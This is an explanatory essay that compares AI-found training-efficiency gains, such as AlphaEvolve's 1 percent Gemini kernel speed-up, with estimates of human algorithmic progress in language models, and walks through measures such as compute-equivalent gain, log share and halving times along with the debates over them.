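# How large are AI-found efficiency gains beside the history of human algorithmic progress?

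## The two kinds of progress being compared

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. In *AI software progress*, a collection of analyses, the research organisation Epoch AI attributes this fall to improvements in algorithms, data quality and training techniques. Human researchers found these improvements for most of the field's history, but AI systems have now begun to find some too.

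The published figures for the two kinds of progress look very far apart. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that found a faster way to run one operation in the training of Gemini, Google's language model, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that research between 2014 and 2023 improved models by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have.

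These numbers differ in how they were obtained as well as in size. Google's engineers could time the old and new code on the same chips. The 22,000-fold gain is an estimate that Ho and colleagues call a naive extrapolation, and no comparison within their dataset shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens such estimates to the way economists measure productivity: researchers take the growth in capabilities, subtract the part explained by extra computing power, and credit algorithms with the rest. The rest also includes gains from cleaner training text, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate better data from better use of data.

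### What training a language model consumes

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, the model receives text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

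The unit of work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out a rule of thumb that the field still uses. To make a prediction, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes 2 FLOP. Working out the adjustments costs about 4 more. For N parameters and D tokens, the training compute C is therefore

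C ≈ 6 × N × D

A recent example is Beam, which the AI company Reflection describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only part of the network works on any one token. The formula therefore counts only the 23.4 billion parameters active at a time, out of 501.3 billion, and gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, or about 3.2 million chip-hours. For comparison, *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open model from Switzerland, gives figures of around 6 million chip-hours and roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity for a run of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP.

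Both runs are small beside those of the largest companies. A summary of findings from Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One percent of that is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the whole of Beam's pretraining, so a 1 percent saving can be valuable even though it is tiny beside the historical trend. The same percentage also saves more compute each year as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

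### Loss and scaling laws

Developers judge a training run primarily by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and a model's loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3, while a probability of one in five would give a loss of about 1.6.

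Loss falls with scale in a regular way. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that, when developers choose the model size well, loss follows a power law in compute:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

The exponent is small, so progress by brute force is expensive. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent, and lowering it by 10 percent takes roughly eight times the compute. Ho and colleagues work with a later formula, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and which treats model size and data separately:

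L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Researchers fit the constants to real training runs.

Scaling laws are curves fitted to data, not theorems. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Within one regime, the curves can be very accurate. Reflection found that Beam's performance matched the prediction from its smaller models, on a trend spanning four orders of magnitude of compute.

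Researchers can use this regularity to convert a difference in loss into a difference in compute. Suppose a new training method reaches a lower loss than the old method for the same number of FLOP. The old method's curve shows how many FLOP it would have needed to reach the same loss, and the ratio of that number to the FLOP actually used is the new method's efficiency gain. Reflection tested proposed changes to Beam's training recipe this way on a series of smaller models of increasing size. It found that it could not distinguish changes of less than 5 percent from noise, so it could not have detected a 1 percent improvement in how the model learns. A 1 percent cut in running time is much easier to establish, because engineers can time the same operation repeatedly.

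### Where efficiency comes from

Some improvements reduce the number of FLOP a model needs to reach a given loss. They include new architectures (the arrangement of operations in the network), new optimizers (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and smaller changes to the learning method, such as how the network keeps its internal signals within range. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested several of these components on small models and found that most of them each reduced the FLOP needed by less than a factor of two.

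A better split of compute between model size and data also saves FLOP. Because C ≈ 6ND, the same budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. A model that is too small cannot represent what the text contains, while many parameters of one that is too large stay undertrained. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. A developer who switched to their recipe could get a lower loss from the same budget without inventing any new component.

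Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact duplicates. It separated mathematics, code and science from everything else before filtering further, because it found that the usual filters would have discarded 80 to 88 percent of the technical web text it eventually used.

Faster kernels instead perform the same number of FLOP in less time. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. A kernel for large matrices splits the multiplication into tiles, and the tile size sets the balance between calculating and moving data. The DeepMind system improved the tile sizes. This made the kernel 23 percent faster on average, but it sped up training by only 1 percent because most of the work in training is done outside the kernel.

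Kernels can also slow each other down. In Beam's training, one kernel occupied so much of each chip that the programs passing data between chips had to wait. Reflection's engineers replaced it with another existing kernel and cut the time per training step by 10 percent. That is ten times the Gemini saving, though a company training its first open-weight model presumably has more inefficiency to remove than Google does.

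Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves. Chips fall short of the peak when they wait for memory, the network or other software. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1. Beam reached 21 percent in steady running and 18 percent with the slow minutes after each restart included, but these figures don't rank the two runs because Beam is a different sort of model and ran on different chips. Reflection also lost time to breakdowns. The run had to recover 103 times, and only 77 percent of the elapsed time went into steps that survived into the final model. Multiplying 18 percent by 77 percent gives about 14 percent, so roughly a seventh of the arithmetic that the chips could in theory have done in those three weeks went into Beam.

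Savings can also come from beyond a single run, by improving the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines in a data centre. Poor assignments leave resources unused. For example, a machine that has run out of memory can't accept more jobs, even if some of its processors are idle. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement of the same AI system, reports that the system found a new rule for ranking machines that recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

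Ho and colleagues calculate training compute from model size and data, using the 6ND formula. A faster kernel, higher utilisation or a better scheduler changes neither quantity, so none of them can show up directly in the 22,000 figure. The Gemini kernel and the scheduling rule are both gains of this kind. Comparing 1 percent with 22,000 therefore means comparing a saving in chip time with an estimated saving in arithmetic.

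### What counts as an AI-found gain

An AI-found gain is an improvement whose decisive change came from an automated search or an AI agent, regardless of who set the problem. Three cases show how much this definition depends on what counts as "decisive".

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found its tile sizes through an evolutionary search that rewrites a kernel. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluation function that scores any candidate. Language models then propose edits, the evaluator runs and scores each edited program, and the better programs go into a database from which the next round of proposals starts. For the Gemini kernel, the score was running time on real chips. The engineers tuned on half of the matrix shapes they had collected from users and held out the other half to test whether the result generalised.

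This counts as AI-found because no person wrote the rule that made the kernel faster, but the human contribution can still be large. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months working out which goals and constraints would steer the system towards valid solutions. Anyone who thinks that posing a problem well is most of solving it will think this definition gives the AI too much credit.

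A gain counts as human progress if the decisive change was a researcher's own idea, even if an AI assistant wrote all the code. Classifying gains by who wrote the code would not work. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged as of May 2026, so nearly everything Anthropic now does would count as an AI discovery.

The assistant may still have mattered a great deal. Perhaps it let the researcher try ten ideas in the time that two would once have taken, and the ninth was the one that worked. That contribution counts as AI-attributable progress, which is progress that would not have happened without AI help, including help to human researchers. This is broader than the sum of AI-found gains and much harder to measure, because it depends on what the same people would have achieved without the assistant.

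The hardest gains to classify come from an agent that tunes settings from a human-written list, but they are better credited to the humans who chose what to vary. Read literally, the definition includes them, because an automated search picked the winning values. But engineers have used automated searches for years. Novikov and colleagues describe search-based tuning as one of the two traditional ways to choose tile sizes, and Reflection used extensive sweeps over smaller models to help set Beam's learning rate. If picking values from a human list counted as AI discovery, much of the human record would have to be reclassified.

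An improvement is AI-found, however, if it depends on a mechanism that was not on the list and that the agent added itself. In AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication, for example, the human-written program had two adjustable settings, while the evolved program had thirteen, most of which controlled mechanisms the system had added.

### Why the size of the AI share matters

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models and made Gemini's training faster, which is a small instance of AI speeding up its own development. Taken far enough, this process would lead to what Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system is able to design and develop its own successor without human help. Anthropic says this has not happened and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. A one-time gain of 1 percent does little to change the pace of development, but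 if AI supplied a large share of each year's efficiency gains, there would be much less time to check each new model before the next one arrived.

How much algorithmic progress AI systems could supply depends partly on how much of it is incremental. Anthropic argues that ideas as large as the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental work of a kind its models now do well. A reconstruction of the years up to 2023 by Gundlach and colleagues gives reason to doubt that incremental work contributes most of the gains. In it, the move to the transformer and the corrected split between model size and data account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. That result is extrapolated from small models and covers a period before AI agents could do much research. If the pattern has lasted, though, AI systems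 could take over nearly all of the incremental work and still supply only a minor part of the progress until they also produce larger ideas.

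## Putting a one percent saving and a hundredfold gain on the same scale

Researchers compare very different improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which computing power would have to increase to have the same effect. An improvement with a gain of 2 lets a developer reach the same performance with half the compute.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The measure began with techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a calculator. The benchmarks for these techniques have different units, and nobody can say whether 10 more points on a maths test is a bigger advance than 10 more on a knowledge test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, got round this by converting every improvement into training compute, in four steps:

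1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the higher performance of a model with the same compute C and the improvement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute that would reach this higher performance without the improvement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

One of their examples is a technique in which a second model rates 100 candidate answers and submits the best. With it, a 6-billion-parameter model beat a 175-billion-parameter one on mathematical word problems. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

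Most errors enter at the third step, because often nobody has trained a model with compute C′. When Davidson and colleagues assumed a straight-line relationship between test scores and the logarithm of compute, they estimated a gain of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques on a maths benchmark. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and suspected that the straight-line assumption was to blame. A gain also applies only to the test used to measure it. For example, access to a calculator helps a model with arithmetic, whereas extra training compute tends to help with almost everything.

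Gundlach and colleagues adapt the idea to training methods and turn the single factor into a function. Call the old method A and the new one A′. The compute-equivalent gain is the function f for which

A′ with compute C / f(C) performs as well as A with compute C

If f(10^24) is 2, the new method needs 5 × 10^23 FLOP to match what the old method, A, achieves with 10^24. A gain is defined only relative to a specified reference algorithm, which here is A.

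The gain can depend on C because two methods need not improve at the same pace as they scale. Suppose the part of the loss that scaling can remove falls as C^(−α) under the old method and as C^(−α′) under the new one. Setting the two losses equal and solving for f gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents are equal, f is constant and the gain is the same at every scale. If α is 0.05 and α′ is 0.06, the gain grows with the sixth root of compute, or tenfold for every millionfold increase. Small differences in slope therefore matter a great deal over the range of compute the field has covered. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical example of a method with a gain of 2× at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000× at 10^25. Gundlach and colleagues found a real example in the move to the transformer.

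When a gain depends on scale, the two definitions can give different answers. Both are correct, but a gain quoted without a scale is incomplete. Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's budget and calculate how much compute the old method would need to match it, whereas Gundlach and colleagues fix the old method's budget and calculate how much the new method needs. With the exponents above, a method that matches an old 10^24 FLOP run using 10^23 FLOP has a gain of 10 by Gundlach and colleagues' definition. If the new method gets the full 10^24 FLOP, the old one would need about 16 times as much to match it, so the gain by Davidson and colleagues' definition is about 16.

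### From percentages to days of progress

Engineers usually report savings as percentages. If a new method cuts the compute for a run by a fraction r, it uses 1 − r of what the old one used, so the gain is

m = 1 / (1 − r)

The formula also works for running time. Chips that finish a run 10 percent sooner could have performed 1.11 times as many operations in the original time. A factor m is worth log₂(m) halvings of the compute needed, and the halving time of the historical trend turns that into a length of time:

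days of progress = log₂(m) × halving time in days

A hypothetical improvement that cuts compute by 10 percent is a gain of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11 times. The base-2 logarithm of that gain is 0.152, so the improvement equals 0.152 halvings of compute. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of about 8 months. At that historical pace, the field would have made the same saving in about 1.2 months, or 37 days.

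The result is as uncertain as the halving time. Ho and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, so the 10 percent cut could be worth anywhere from 23 to 65 days. The choice of performance level can matter even more. For image classifiers, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy and 0.67 months at 88 percent, so the same cut would be worth 36 days at the lower accuracy and 3 days at the higher. Days of progress are therefore more reliable for comparing gains at a single agreed halving time than for estimating how much calendar time a gain represents.

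Percentages can mislead, because "23 percent faster" and "23 percent less time" are different claims. A program that runs 23 percent faster does 1.23 times as much work per second, so it takes 19 percent less time. A program that takes 23 percent less time does 1.30 times as much work per second. Applied to a whole training run, the first gain would equal 73 days of algorithmic progress and the second 92. The gap widens at higher percentages. A program that is 80 percent faster improves by a factor of 1.8, while one that takes 80 percent less time improves by a factor of 5.

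Reports don't always make clear whether a percentage means an increase in speed or a cut in time. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy applied 20 changes found by an AI agent to a small language model and got an "11% speed up in the time it took to train". If training ran 11 percent faster, the gain is a factor of 1.11, worth 37 days of human algorithmic progress. If it took 11 percent less time, the gain is a factor of 1.12, worth 41 days. The difference is small here and negligible for a 1 percent change.

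Speeding up one component speeds up the whole run by less, so only the figure for the whole run can be compared with the historical gains. If an operation takes up a fraction p of the running time and becomes s times faster, the whole run becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that speeding up a Gemini kernel by 23 percent cut training time by 1 percent, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5 percent of training time. In *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote kernels for running finished models, and speed-ups of 1.6 to 6.6 times on the kernels made the complete model at most 1.25 times faster.

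### Log share

Gains multiply, so their logarithms add. The log share of an improvement uses this to say how large it is beside the total:

log share = ln(m) / ln(total gain)

The NanoGPT speedrun shows why logarithms are needed. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Halving the time at the start would have saved more than 22 minutes, while halving it now would save 43 seconds. The two halvings are equal on a logarithmic scale, whereas measuring progress in minutes saved would credit the early contestants with nearly all of it.

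METR also sorted the records by where the idea came from. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries gave a combined speed-up of 6.7×, ideas they adapted gave 3.0×, and ideas they invented gave 1.6×. Multiplied together, these make about 32×, which matches the overall speed-up of 31× apart from rounding. On a log scale, imported ideas account for 55 percent of the overall speed-up and invented ones for 14 percent.

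Ho and colleagues applied both conversions to the transformer. They estimated its gain at about 7× and divided log 7 by the log of the total gain, 20,000×. They concluded that the transformer accounted for around 20 percent of the algorithmic gains over nine years, or nearly two years of progress.

A log share is not very sensitive to the total. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain of 3,360×, less than a sixth of the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues estimate. Yet the hypothetical 10 percent cut has a log share of 1.3 percent with the smaller total and 1.1 percent with the larger. Both totals count arithmetic operations rather than running time, so the log share of a saving in running time only compares its size with theirs.

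The table applies the formulas with a halving time of 8 months and a total gain of 22,000×.

| Improvement | Gain | Halvings | Time at the historical pace | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent less compute | 1.01× | 0.0145 | 3.5 days | 0.1% |
| 10 percent less compute | 1.11× | 0.152 | 37 days | 1.1% |
| Half the compute | 2× | 1 | 8 months | 6.9% |
| Hundredfold gain | 100× | 6.64 | 4.4 years | 46% |

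On this scale, a hundredfold gain equals about 458 savings of 1 percent each, provided that those savings multiply in full.

### Do small gains multiply?

Gundlach and colleagues tested this with ablations. They started from a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They repeated this for several components, including the way the model encodes word order and the way it rescales its internal signals. Finally, they replaced four components at once with older versions.

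Multiplying the separate estimates for those four changes predicts a gain of 3.55×, but together the changes gave only 1.33×. Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that was standard for language before 2017. The combined gain was 7.9×, while multiplying the separate estimates predicts 21.7×.

The 21.7× in the second comparison is the 3.55× from the first multiplied by about 6 for the step from the LSTM to an early transformer. Both predictions are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so practically the whole shortfall comes from the four small changes, not the one large step.

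Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall by comparison with a car. A Model T engine might perform far worse in an otherwise modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts don't suit it. Anyone who used this test would overestimate how much engines had improved, and the same is true for every other part. Similarly, an old component may do badly in a modern AI model partly because developers chose everything else to work with its replacement.

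A test in the other direction found much less overlap. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added three improvements to a plainer model, first separately and then together. In a model of about 50 million parameters, the separate gains multiply to 3.65×, and the measured combined gain was 3.48×. In one of about 110 million parameters, the figures were 1.92× and 1.80×. Even these shortfalls may be noise. One of the improvements, FlashAttention, computes the same result as the standard method in less time, so it shouldn't change how many training steps a model needs. But the smaller model showed a gain of 1.06× from it, an error about as large as the shortfalls.

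The estimate also depends on the method of measurement. Gundlach and colleagues took their 1.33× from fitted scaling laws. When they used individual training curves instead, the same four changes were worth 2.7×, much closer to the predicted 3.55×. Separately measured gains probably tend to overlap, but the size of the overlap is uncertain.

The uncertainty greatly affects any sum of small gains. Suppose a developer tests twenty changes one at a time and finds that each saves 1 percent. Added up, the savings equal 71 days of progress. They would equal about 16 days if the changes overlapped as heavily as the four in the scaling-law comparison, where the combined gain was less than a quarter of the predicted gain on a logarithmic scale. With the mild overlap in Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, they would equal about 64 days. The straight sum is better treated as a likely upper limit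 than as an estimate.

Savings in running time should combine more predictably, at least when they affect separate operations that run one after another, because the seconds saved add up. But kernels can also interfere with each other. When Oliaro and colleagues switched on all of an agent's kernels together, 37 percent of the winning kernels for whole layers stopped working correctly.

Developers can avoid the problem by measuring the whole set at once, as Karpathy did with his 20 changes. The speedrun also avoids it, because each record builds on all the earlier ones and the gains from each step therefore multiply to the overall gain. The credit each step gets still depends partly on the order in which the changes were made. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) acknowledges this about its own results, in which four successive reductions add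 up to exactly 13.2 minutes. Each reduction is measured from the step before, so they would add up exactly whether or not the techniques are independent.

### One-off gains and rates of progress

A 10 percent cut provides its 37 days of progress only once. The developer keeps saving 10 percent on every later run, but the second run is no more efficient than the first. Sustaining a rate of progress requires continually finding new improvements. When the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year. To match that pace with 1 percent savings alone, developers would have to find 103 a year, or one every three and a half days, with no overlap between them.

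A one-off gain can also look like ongoing progress if it is measured against an old enough algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. They assume these models are twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every scale, so the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2×. The same models' gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, even without any new inventions, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens with scale.

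## How fast human researchers have improved training efficiency

The best-known estimate is that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance every 8 months. Other estimates of the halving time range from 2 months to 6 years, largely because they measure different things.

### The eight-month estimate

Ho and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and some evaluations of their own. Their calculation needed each model's publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text, and loss on one of three standard test texts, all of which they had for 231 models. They used at most three models from any one paper to limit the influence of any single project.

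Few of these models differ only in their date, so a direct comparison of old and new was impossible. Instead, Ho and colleagues took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let the passage of time act like extra parameters and extra data:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the publication year, Y₀ is a fixed starting year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. A model from a later year counts as if it had more parameters and more training text than it did. Effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, so it grows at the rate a + b even when N and D stay the same. The halving time is ln 2 / (a + b). A halving time of 8 months gives an a + b of 1.04 per year, so effective compute grows 2.83-fold each year.

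Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of this formula. They tested each version by leaving out one language model at a time, fitting the formula to the others and predicting the left-out model's result. Their preferred version accounted for about 91 percent of the variation in the left-out results and gave a halving time of 8.4 months.

The 22,000-fold total comes from extending the trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Compounding makes this total very sensitive to the halving time. A total of 22,000× implies a halving time of about 7.5 months. A halving time of 8 months would give about 11,600×, 14 months would give 210×, and 5 months would give about 3.2 million×.

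### Why the published error ranges differ

Ho and colleagues gave a range of 5 to 14 months at 95 percent confidence in their March 2024 preprint, and about 2 to 22 months at 90 percent in the NeurIPS version later that year. The range more than doubled in width, even though lowering the confidence level should narrow it.

The ranges cover different kinds of uncertainty. The preprint's range comes from the preferred formula alone, so it reflects noise in the data but not uncertainty about which formula is right. For the conference version, Ho and colleagues pooled results from many variants of the formula, so that range includes both. In that version, the preferred formula alone gave a fairly narrow range of 3.3 to 11.3 months, with a central estimate of 6.1. The confidence level of the pooled range is unclear because the paper gives it as 90 percent in the abstract and 95 percent in the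 body.

Anson Ho, the study's first author, gives another reason in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He says the range widened because the team updated its data. That can't be the main reason if the preferred formula's narrower range comes from the same updated data, as it presumably does. Ho also says that another researcher found a bug in the study's code, but that the bug did not change the numbers much.

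### Estimates from image recognition

Two earlier studies measured progress in image classifiers. Hernandez and Brown (2020), whose work Ho and colleagues summarise, rebuilt well-known classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, or 1.7× a year, which means it halved about every 15 months. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical formula to published results and found that the compute needed halved every 9 months.

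The estimates of 9 months for images and 8 months for language agree closely, but they are not independent. Ho and colleagues, who included Erdil and Besiroglu, adapted the method those two had used for images to study language. Any bias in the method could affect both estimates.

### Selection bias

One possible bias comes from assuming that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. But some companies have better methods than others, and each chooses how much data and compute to use with its own methods in mind. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can distort the estimated rate in either direction.

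If developers with better methods also train on more data, the estimate of algorithmic progress comes out too low. Their models do better for both reasons, but the formula includes only the data, so it attributes the whole improvement to data. This overstates the effect of extra data, which makes the progress made over time look equivalent to a smaller increase in data. If developers with better methods instead save money by using less data, the estimate comes out too high. In simulations with a true rate of 45 percent a year, Whitfill got an estimate of 16.5 percent when better methods went with more data and 93 percent when they went with less.

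Whitfill also roughly estimates the size of the bias. The exponent that links data to loss is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill concludes, as a first pass, that the study overstates the rate about ninefold. Ho calls this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

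Taken literally, the correction would lengthen the halving time from 8 months to 6 years and shrink the total gain from 2014 to 2023 to about 3×. A gain that small is hard to believe, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 6.3× between an LSTM and a modern transformer even in tiny training runs of 10^15 FLOP, according to the essay from Epoch AI. Part of the mismatch between the exponents probably arises because the experiments allow for E, the loss that no amount of scaling can remove, while most of Ho and colleagues' formulas leave it out. Leaving out E flattens the fitted curve, but it also flattens the estimated effect of time, so much of the error should cancel out of the rate. Ho and colleagues found that including E made little difference to the halving time. The direction of any remaining bias is unknown.

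### Byrnes's case against the exponentials

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. He described a steady flow of improvements, many of about 1.2×, some of about 2× and an occasional one of about 10×. Unlike Ho and colleagues, he included better ways of running a model on its hardware.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) argues that both the 8-month halving time and Amodei's guess are misleading. Byrnes, who says he is far from an expert on the subject, accepts that the transformer and the corrected split between model size and data were very important. He estimates that all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30 percent a year.

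He objects that the 8-month figure counts the transformer's widening advantage over the LSTM as new progress. Developers who switched to the transformer in 2018 and invented nothing afterward would still have seemed more efficient each year, only because they trained larger models.

Byrnes doubts Amodei's guess of 4× a year because it compounds to about 16,000× over seven years, which he finds hard to believe for models that are all still transformers. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 percent of their peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40 percent because the larger cluster spends more time passing data around. If its engineers get back to 60 percent, that is a real 1.5× improvement, but it only restores the original utilisation. Multiplying this 1.5× by the growth in the number of chips would count the same computing power twice.

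One reader of the post objected that Amodei was guessing the current rate and never said it had held for seven years. Another pointed out that Ho and colleagues' data includes many models from after 2018, of various sizes and dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the formula should in principle show no progress among them. Byrnes agreed that later models are much better for the same compute, but said the disagreement was about how much better. The data can't easily settle this because newer models also tend to be larger.

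A third reader, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested only six innovations while the field had produced more than 40. The omissions included Muon, a newer optimizer that the reader credited with a gain of about 2×. One of Gundlach's co-authors replied that Muon and several other innovations on the list fell outside the study period, which ended in mid-2023. Byrnes had originally estimated the improvements other than the transformer and the corrected data split at 3 to 5×, and raised this to 10× when he revised his post.

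Ho's essay is the best reply to the argument as a whole, partly because he accepts that a few scale-dependent innovations may account for a large part of the measured trend. But he points out that capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence can't explain. He also compares gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, with GPT-3 from 2020. They took about the same compute to train, but the newer model does much better on a broad knowledge test. Ho calculates that this corresponds to progress of 2 to 5× a year.

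The 8-month trend can therefore be a roughly accurate measure of how much less compute developers need but a poor measure of how often they have new ideas. A new improvement found by an AI system looks larger beside Byrnes's 30 percent a year than beside a trend that also includes the growing value of old inventions.

### What a GPT-2 costs now

Byrnes checks his account against the cost of reproducing GPT-2, the language model OpenAI trained in 2019. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000. Karpathy's nanochat, an open training program, now matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, using eight Nvidia H100 chips for three hours. The cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years, halving every 9 months on average.

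That is close to Ho and colleagues' 8 months, but it measures dollars and so includes cheaper hardware. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Faster execution on the chips | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Only the total was measured. The hardware factor is based on Epoch AI's estimate that computing power per dollar rises 30 percent a year, and Byrnes chose the other three factors as plausible numbers that would account for the rest. The gains from algorithms and data are the ones comparable to Ho and colleagues' trend. They multiply to 40×, which is about 1.7× a year, or a halving time of 16 months.

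Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, breaks down a similar saving. Karpathy reproduced GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, for $672 in 2024. Gundlach puts the original cost at up to $50,000. He estimates that hardware became about 11 times cheaper and that the new run needed about a third of the FLOP. Together these would reduce the cost to about $1,500, which leaves a factor of about 2.25 for using the chips more efficiently. He warns that this last factor could be anything from negligible to fairly large, because the prices and the amount of text GPT-2 trained on are uncertain. The hardware estimate matters just as much, since replacing Byrnes's 6× with Gundlach's 11× would reduce the non-hardware part of Byrnes's breakdown from 100× to about 55×.

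Gundlach estimates the rate of progress in FLOP alone from the NanoGPT speedrun, where the training data and model size stay the same, and finds an improvement of 1.61× a year. A separate reconstruction by Whitfill gives a similar rate, for a combined range of 1.6 to 1.7×. Contestants made the speedrun's improvements in under two years, but they started from a recipe modelled on GPT-2, so Gundlach spreads the total of about 30× over the seven years since 2019.

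This rate is lower than Ho and colleagues' for at least two reasons. The starting point is already a transformer, so the rate excludes the gain from switching from the LSTM. The models are also small, which leaves out gains that appear only at large scale. But some of the contestants' tricks may work only for models of that size, which would make 1.6× too high for larger ones.

### How much of the progress is data

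Including better data raises Gundlach's estimate to about 2.2× a year. Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2 needed fewer than 10 billion tokens to match the original, which was probably trained on 100 billion. Gundlach attributes only part of this saving in tokens to better text, because OpenAI had trained the original on the same text many times, and a larger collection would have avoided that waste. He suspects that better text alone, with the amount held fixed, accounts for a 2 to 4× saving.

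In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) attributes most of the gains to better training data. He contrasts Meta's Llama 2, which trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Alibaba's later Qwen3, which trained on vast amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 scores far higher on benchmarks because Alibaba chose data to suit those tests. Llama 2 probably has more knowledge of obscure web content, such as forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure this.

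Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took one published training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from a set of pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered selection from the wider web. They trained small models on different combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest compute budget, the newer data improved training efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7.

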